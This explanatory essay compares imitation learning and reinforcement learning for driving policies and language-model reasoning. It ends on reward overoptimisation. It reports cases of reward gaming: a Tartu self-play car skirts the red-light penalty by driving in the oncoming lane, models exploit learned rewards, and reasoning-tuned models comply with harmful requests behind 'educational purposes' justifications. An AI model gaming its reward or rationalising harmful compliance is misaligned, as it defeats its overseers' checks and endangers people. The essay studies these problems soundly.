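$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The first term, $J(\pi)$, is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The second is the imitation weight $\lambda$ times the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions over the $|D|$ recorded steps. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is pure RL, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches pure cloning.

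The reward term averages over situations the policy reaches, while the imitation term averages over situations in the recordings. Suppose that braking in some emergency earns 5 points more than driving on, and that the recorded drivers braked half the time. Let $\lambda = 10$, and ignore any effect on later decisions. If the emergency is as common in the recordings as in the policy's own driving, the best policy brakes 62% of the time. If it is ten times rarer in the recordings, the imitation term has a tenth of the weight there, and the best policy brakes 91% of the time. Imitation therefore has more influence where data are dense, and reward has more where they are sparse, without anyone having to label the situations.

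The reward has only two parts:

$$r_{\text{collision}} = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0), \qquad r_{\text{off-road}} = \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

$d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance in metres to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car 3 metres from both the nearest vehicle and the edge, while on the road, gets 0 for both parts. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle gets −0.6 for the first part, and a car a metre or more off the road gets −2 for the second.

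Lu and colleagues' reward only penalises danger, so a car parked in the middle of a lane would get a perfect score as long as nothing came near it. The reward can leave out speed, comfort and traffic rules because the policy learns these through the imitation term, from recordings that contain plenty of ordinary driving.

### What the Waymo study found

Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with cloning, with SAC alone, and with MGAIL, a form of adversarial imitation related to GAIL. They trained all four policies on the hardest 10%, the best training set overall. The table shows the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road. The last column compares the distance each policy covered with the human driver's.

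| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of driving scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 40% less often than RL alone. Its failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than behavior cloning's on those scenarios and just under 1 point lower on the hardest half, which fits the idea that reward matters most where good examples are few.

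On the full test set, though, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than BC-SAC. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the 38% still applies only to hard cases. BC-SAC also covered less distance in ten seconds, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car got significantly further without becoming much less safe, so the shorter distance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A large progress reward made the results worse.

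The policy trained with RL alone drove unnaturally. It swerved, accelerated abruptly and often chose the most extreme steering and acceleration available. In one test, its car slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

#### Training on the hardest 1%

The hardest 1% supplied only 40,000 training segments. Trained on these alone, BC-SAC failed in 3.61% of the hardest tests, about the same as when it trained on all 6.4 million segments (3.72%). Training on only the hardest segments reduced cloning's failure rate on the hardest tests from 9.74% to 7.66%, but raised it on the full test set from 4.35% to 6.85%. A policy cloned only from hard segments has too few examples of normal driving, while BC-SAC can still learn from the reward what to avoid. However, the distance BC-SAC covered fell to 75% and varied widely between training runs.

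#### Drivers who don't react

The other road users in these tests were replayed from recordings and followed their original paths whatever the policy did, so if the policy braked where the human driver hadn't, the car behind could drive into it. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a replayed road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. Adversarial imitation clipped other objects or left the road in 24 of its failures, and BC-SAC did so in 10. BC-SAC, whose reward has no term for lanes, also had 7 collisions after moving into another lane, while adversarial imitation had none.

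The segments last only ten seconds, which limits how far the car can stray from the recorded drive but also means that mistakes that take longer to develop go unseen. The classifier measures how hard a segment was for one planning program, which the researchers use as a stand-in for how rare it is. Difficulty doesn't always match rarity, since a busy junction can be hard but common, and an unusual event can be easy to handle.

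### Later work on hard cases

Newer research still uses RL mainly to improve policies first trained by imitation. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this RL's most valuable role in driving. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies residual RL only where a cloned policy is likely to fail. One reason to limit RL in this way is that it can make a cloned driving policy worse, as *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns. The paper also shows examples of bad human driving in a large real-world data set.

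Near misses may be especially useful for training. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, one of the two researchers who described the curse of rarity, says near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. Unlike crashes, which only teach a model what to avoid, they also teach it how to get out of trouble. Training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track.

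### Driving learned by self-play

A simulator can produce any number of emergencies, but it needs other drivers who react. *Self-play* provides these drivers by having copies of the same policy drive every car.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy through self-play, without any human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, the policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. They estimated the cost at less than $5 per million km, which puts the whole run under $8,000. The reward covered destinations, collisions, lane position, traffic signals and smoothness. The weights on these terms varied between simulated drivers, so some ran red lights and a few drove against traffic.

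Most of this practice was still uneventful, so the program discarded the steps that had turned out about as well as predicted, up to 80% of the total, and trained on the rest. This is a practical answer to Liu and Feng's problem because the discarded steps would have added little to the training.

The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, two of which use recorded real traffic. On one of these, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a separate simulation with every driver set to be careful, it averaged 3 million km between incidents. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with strangers, while the simulated drivers were all copies of one policy.

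That difference matters more in driving than in Go. A Go program only has to beat its opponent, but drivers have to agree on conventions. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if everyone does it, and self-play could settle on either.

#### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data it takes to prevent this. The reward was just +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a clone on a small amount of human driving, then ran self-play with a penalty for differing from the clone, again weighted by $\lambda$. Unlike the Waymo study, which applied imitation only to recorded situations, this method compares the policy with the clone in the situations the policy itself reaches, so the clone has some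 influence even in unrecorded situations.

The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the car caused a collision with replayed human road users. The imitation method, SMART, also includes practice in simulation.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
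| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 30 hours brought no further improvement. The remaining collisions were also less severe. In a comparison of the best policies, the share involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars also kept larger gaps and gave way more often.

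However, the policy trained with human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6% for pure self-play. As a result, the share of trips completed without any collision or departure hardly changed (96.8% and 96.7%). The human data improved how the policy behaved around other road users more than it improved overall reliability. The method also used human data beyond the half hour, because the maps, starting positions and destinations all came from Waymo's recordings. On the 200 hardest scenarios, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

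In one of their comparisons, policies trained only among replayed drivers caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with replayed drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% when they shared the road with copies of themselves. The Waymo study both trained and tested BC-SAC among replayed drivers, so the reported failure rates may be too low for traffic that reacts.

Researchers disagree about whether self-play should use any human driving data. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation keeps the policy from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that without a human model the policy may become unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse and colleagues' results favour using a small amount of human data for cars that will drive among people. *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over RL with a single learning car, so self-play itself may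 not be essential.

#### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one benchmark, and Gigaflow scored 93. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one they studied more closely was trained on only 57 years of simulated driving.

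The reward's only term for pedestrians was a penalty for hitting them. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped 39% of the time. When someone was already crossing, it drove across in front of them 15% of the time. It also sometimes avoided the penalty for red lights by going around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding rewards for some of these cases. They haven't found a general formula for whether a car has given way properly, and suggest learning that kind of behaviour from human driving.

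### From simulated positions to cameras

Gigaflow's policy receives the positions of nearby cars as numbers, but a real car has to estimate them from sensor data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) finds that direct RL from camera images takes too much compute for large models, so it uses a version of DAgger instead. *OPTED* (2026) first trains a teacher by RL on simple map data, then trains a camera-based student to copy the teacher in situations the student has reached. Both methods therefore return to imitation in the last step, but the expert is now a program that can label as many emergencies as the trainers want.

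*TerraTransfer* (2026) trains its teacher on real street maps but no recorded traffic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy trained elsewhere to a new city through self-play on that city's map. Even so, *OPTED* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated RL on camera-based models at the scale that superhuman driving would require.

### What companies report using

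Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a combination of imitation learning and RL. The company trains its driving model by RL in simulation, where a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The Critic also searches records of real driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and adds them to the training data. The company used to rely heavily on data from human driving, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than its human drivers. A separate system in the car checks every path the model proposes.

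Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. That figure is for the whole system, including the checks, so it doesn't show how much RL contributes.

Waymo (2026) has built a simulator for situations its cars have never encountered, using Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that not all experts are convinced such data match reality. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In two earlier programs that generate crashes, the other cars mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas real drivers brake harder as a crash approaches. A policy trained on such crashes would learn to handle emergencies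 that rarely happen. Peng and colleagues made the simulated drivers more realistic by guiding them with reconstructions of real crashes, which are themselves scarce.

Companies therefore still want recordings. The trade publication TTNews reports that Nvidia and Uber are working together to collect millions of hours of driving for robotaxis. At the rate found in the 100-car study, each million hours would contain about 19,000 crashes and near-crashes.

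## Language models: worked solutions or checked answers

Recordings of experts at work are scarce for language models too. People have published plenty of solutions to maths problems, but these usually leave out the false starts and checking that led to them. A model that copies them sees few examples of what to do after a mistake, much like a self-driving car trained on uneventful traffic.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Engineers can then teach it to solve problems by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate written solutions, or by RL with an automatic check. In this kind of RL, the model writes its own attempts, and a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code on test cases. This requires an answer key or test cases, but no worked solutions.

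### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the RL algorithm in most of the experiments below. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, picking tokens at random from its own probabilities so that the answers differ.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
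3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and the tokens of below-average answers less probable.
5. The updated model answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

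If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

The full objective limits how far the model can move at once:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

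Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the model now gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the term for a good answer stops growing once that answer has become 20% more probable. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself, though some teams leave it out.

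An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the model, and the reward is hard to predict because the model may later correct a mistake. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage then depends entirely on the other answers to that question, so GRPO often needs many more answers per question.

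#### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per group. The chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. Every reward in such a group is 0, so every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. On average, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one group that contains a success. Groups of 16 reduce the share of wasted groups to 85%, but each group requires twice as many attempts. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99.9% of groups of eight are wasted.

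SFT can learn from a written solution even if the model could not have found it by itself, because the solution supplies a target for every token. Worked solutions are therefore most useful on the problems where GRPO learns least.

A group of eight right answers is as uninformative as a group of eight wrong ones, so GRPO learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this automatic selection and tries to give SFT the same benefit by filtering the SFT training data.

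### DeepSeek-R1, with and without worked solutions

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) tested RL without worked solutions by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and called the result R1-Zero. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The reward had two parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The maths questions included no proofs, because a program could not easily judge whether a proof was correct.

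On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

R1-Zero was trained by RL without worked solutions, but its base model had already seen many in pretraining. That model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of maths and code, and DeepSeek-AI credits this with enabling it to produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, only about 7% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so GRPO had correct attempts to learn from at the start.

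R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages. The first was SFT on a few thousand worked solutions, and the second was RL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the third was SFT on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's best answers with general material. The fourth was RL that also used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The table gives scores on the AIME and a Chinese maths olympiad, on programming contests from the website Codeforces, and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

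| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad | Codeforces rating | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| R1 after the first SFT | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after the first RL | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1 after the second SFT | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| R1 after the second RL | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

After the first SFT, R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was far worse at competition maths. RL then recovered most of the difference on the AIME. The finished R1 was only 2 points ahead of R1-Zero on that test and 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad. The worked solutions seem to have improved readability and instruction-following more than maths. But the stages used different data and amounts of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either method.

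The first worked solutions also came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled its answers, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. The "expert" that R1 imitated was therefore mostly a model trained by RL. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on the larger model's solutions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* notes that this can produce better reasoning than RL in relatively small models. RL has to find the solutions only once, and SFT can then teach them to other models with little compute.

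A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential" in the field. R1 also made it more pressing to know which method teaches skills that carry over to new tasks, if both can teach a model to reason.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave its answer in its title, which became a slogan. In one of its two tasks, the model has to combine four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions included the new values. In the other, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had a text version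 and an image version.

A Llama model with 11 billion parameters first received some SFT, then either more SFT or RL, with the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results under the changed rules. The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
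| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT's losses are the most striking result. RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points under the new card rule. It gained more when the change was visual. Training with RL on New York streets raised the success rate on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

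RL's gains also depended on the model receiving the checker's verdict and trying again. In a separate comparison on the text card game, performance under the new rule improved by 6 points when the model had ten attempts per problem, but by only half a point when it had one.

RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every RL run failed because the model gave rambling responses in which the checker couldn't find an answer to score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, RL couldn't restore its performance under the new rule. So the claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes applies to RL that starts from a moderately fine-tuned model.

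#### Varying the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues argued in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025) that the training data were to blame. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model never needs to read that line. They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but had to use the numbers 1 to 4 in the test.

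The researchers built a fake test to find out what the failing models were doing. The prompt called for numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Models trained by SFT did almost as well on this test as on the original task, which means they were still solving the puzzles but ignoring the new instruction. The training data never showed which cue mattered, as with the car that braked when its dashboard light came on.

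Lin and colleagues fixed this by replacing the four commands with random words in each training example and stating their meanings in the prompt. Models trained by SFT on these examples could follow the new instructions and remained about as good at the original task. Harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, also required training examples that showed the reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these two games. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by RL.

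#### Training for longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues replied that some experiments had stopped training too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 maths problems with long, checked solutions written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at maths but gained little on some other tasks and got worse at following instructions, which reproduced the earlier finding. Over eight passes, performance outside maths typically fell and then recovered. By the end, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

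The quality of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. A set of poorer maths solutions lowered the coding score to 20.4%, while long solutions to an unrelated toy arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up habits from the game solutions, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the same data, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the habits that made them effective.

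Training on long solutions improved the models' reasoning but also made them comply with harmful requests more often, sometimes after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes". Training on solutions without the long reasoning did much less damage to safety.

### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

The comparisons so far had given SFT far less data than RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 17,400 maths problems and tested it on five maths benchmarks and twelve tests of reasoning in other areas.

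The RL run used GRPO with eight attempts per problem. It raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. The solutions for SFT came either from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, or from the model that RL had just produced from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The smaller data sets had at most one correct solution per problem, which gave 15,607 examples from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the RL-trained model. The largest sets had about 138,000 examples each, to match the number of attempts in RL.

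The table gives the average score on the twelve tests outside maths, where RL scored 43.8.

| Source of the SFT solutions | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% stronger model | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% stronger model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

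With about 15,000 examples, SFT did clearly worse than RL wherever the solutions came from. SFT on the best set of this size, with 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained model, scored 40.1. With 138,000 examples, SFT on the RL-trained model's attempts matched RL. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but the evidence supports a tie because that gap is no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs.

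On the smaller data sets, part of the gap seems to reflect how the model presented its answers rather than how it reasoned. Two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for more than 70% of SFT's shortfall. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score around 10%, but the model trained on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%. This suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a form the grading program could read. Chu and colleagues' untrained model had the same trouble, and Lin and colleagues' models failed because they ignored instructions. In all three cases, the apparent failure to generalise was at least partly due to models not answering in the required way.

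#### What the extra attempts add

About 39,600 of the 138,000 attempts had the right final answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these alone did almost as well as reinforcement learning, and adding the 98,600 wrong attempts made the two equal. This is surprising because a model trained to imitate attempts normally reproduces their mistakes. Other models graded a sample of the wrong attempts and judged the intermediate steps mostly correct in 82% to 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with right ones didn't improve the result.

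Hou and colleagues think that the extra attempts help because they contain rare methods. They had a model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods. With one solution per problem, the RL-trained model's data covered 101 of them well enough to count, and with eight, 132. Models trained on more attempts used the rarer methods more often in the tests outside maths, and solved more questions with them. Small sets of driving data can likewise miss rare emergencies.

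Training three times on the 39,600 correct attempts gave worse results than training once on all 138,000, though it used almost as much computation. Ren and colleagues, however, had found that a model learned more from 2,500 examples seen eight times than from 20,000 seen once. Both findings may hold, since Ren and colleagues used much smaller data sets of long solutions, which a model may have to see several times to learn at all.

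#### The best examples came from RL

This result undermines the claim that SFT can't generalise, but it doesn't show that a team can do without RL. The SFT runs that matched RL used data entirely or mostly from a model that RL had already trained. With 138,000 solutions from the stronger model alone, SFT was still 7 points behind RL. A second experiment, on Qwen3-8B-Base, showed a similar pattern with a smaller gap. RL scored 42.5, SFT on the stronger model's solutions scored 39.7, and SFT on an even mixture scored 42.6.

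The amount of data also matters. A checking program can score 138,000 attempts in a training run, but few teams could pay people to write that many solutions. Supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning only once worked examples were no longer scarce.

### Why RL makes a model forget less

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when trained by RL and by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained by RL kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by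 SFT lost more of them the better they learned the new task.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over questions $x$ from the *new* task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) \right]$$

An engineer can therefore estimate forgetting without testing the old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this more closely with a small network trained to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. SFT used labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct answers, so the network might have to learn to answer "0" where it had strongly preferred "4". RL rewarded either answer, so the network could keep its preference. A simple curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71%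 for the language models.

SFT could avoid this forgetting if it had the right labels. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL did. Like Hou and colleagues' results, this suggests that the source of the examples matters more than the algorithm. RL gets suitable examples automatically because the model writes them. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own attempts, has the same advantage.

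Another group had proposed that models trained with RL forget less because they also learn from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a version of RL that learned only from right answers, and the trained model still stayed close to the original. However, their language models were small. Ren and colleagues point out that keeping old abilities differs from applying new ones to unfamiliar tasks.

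### Whether to start with SFT

DeepSeek's R1-Zero did well without any SFT before RL, while Chu and colleagues' Llama model learned nothing without it. The results are compatible if the success of RL depends on how often the model produces a correct answer that the checker can read. DeepSeek's base model did so often enough from the start, and the Llama model almost never did.

Too much SFT can also make a model a worse starting point for RL. Suppose SFT has made a model 99.9% certain to use a wrong approach to a problem. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will then include any other approach, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several gentler forms of SFT that address this by keeping some probability on alternative steps. Hou and colleagues also cite work showing that a high score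 after SFT may be a poor guide to how much a model will then gain from RL. The checkpoint with the best SFT score may be one that no longer explores other approaches.

Other methods in Yu and colleagues' survey use SFT and RL at the same time. Some use SFT for problems the model never solves and RL for those it sometimes solves, so that fewer groups are wasted. One method, TRAPO, gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it finish. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 63% of the time, it solves the problem about 1% of the time. If it receives the first seven steps, its chance rises to 25%, and the share of groups of eight with no success falls from 92% to 10%. A few worked solutions can help a lot when RL uses them like this, because they only have to bring the model close enough to succeed occasionally.

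### Human data or experience

These experiments reflect a larger disagreement about how long AI systems will need human examples. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data are approaching their limits in fields such as maths, coding and science. Systems that imitate people can become competent at many things, but they can't discover what people don't yet know, and they inherit people's mistakes. A system trained to reason like people of an earlier century would have explained the world in that century's terms, and it would have had to act and observe the results to correct its errors.

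Silver and Sutton want systems that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. They object to rewards based only on an expert's opinion of a proposed action, and would rather a system learn from people who have eaten a cake than from a judge who has read the recipe. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

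Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an intelligent system has to learn what will happen, whereas a language model learns what a person would say. In his view, predicting the next word gives the model no real goal because it has no effect on the world. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so he rejected the idea that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge to build on through experience. When Patel brought up language models' success at olympiad problems, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves.

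Patel replied that imitation and RL complement each other, an argument he developed in an essay after the interview. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before RL can improve it, and pretraining makes those first successes possible. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which can't power a civilisation for ever but may have been a necessary step towards something better. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a related point in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), responding to Sutton's use of animals as the model of learning from experience. A newborn zebra can run within minutes of birth, so it doesn't start from nothing. Evolution prepared it, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude, practical substitute for evolution.

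The arithmetic of GRPO strongly supports Patel's view that language models need pretraining. If a model with random weights had to produce one particular answer of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would succeed on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins each game, but a maths problem has no opponent to beat, so a random string of tokens almost always scores 0.

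The case for human examples is much weaker after pretraining than during it. R1-Zero, which was trained without them after pretraining, scored nearly as high as R1 on AIME, and the most successful SFT data in Hou and colleagues' study came from a model trained by RL. Where a program can check the answers, people's worked solutions now mainly help start RL and make the model's output readable.

Many tasks have no such check. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and limited RL to a few hundred steps, because longer training encouraged the model to exploit the learned reward. These experiments also don't answer Sutton's objection about learning on the job. R1 was trained on a fixed set of questions and stopped learning when training ended, so it can't learn from whether its advice to a user turned out to be right.

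## Policies that exploit errors in the reward

DeepSeek kept RL on its learned rewards short because a reward can be right about nearly every answer a model writes and still spoil the training. RL moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, some of which are very good and some of which score highly only because of errors in the reward.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question. Each answer has a true value, which nobody can see, and a score, which is the true value plus a random error. The true values and the errors both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program picks the answer with the highest score.

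With 100 answers, the highest score is about 3.5 on average, but the answer that earned it has a true value of only about 1.8. The errors average zero over all the answers, but not over the ones that come out on top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell-curve errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{value})}{\text{Var}(\text{value}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

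The two variances are equal here, so half of any high score is error. This is wasteful but fairly harmless, because searching longer still finds better answers.

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring. It scores 10, but its true value is −5.

| Answers to choose from | Highest score, no flaw | True value of that answer | True value of the chosen answer, with the flaw |
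|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

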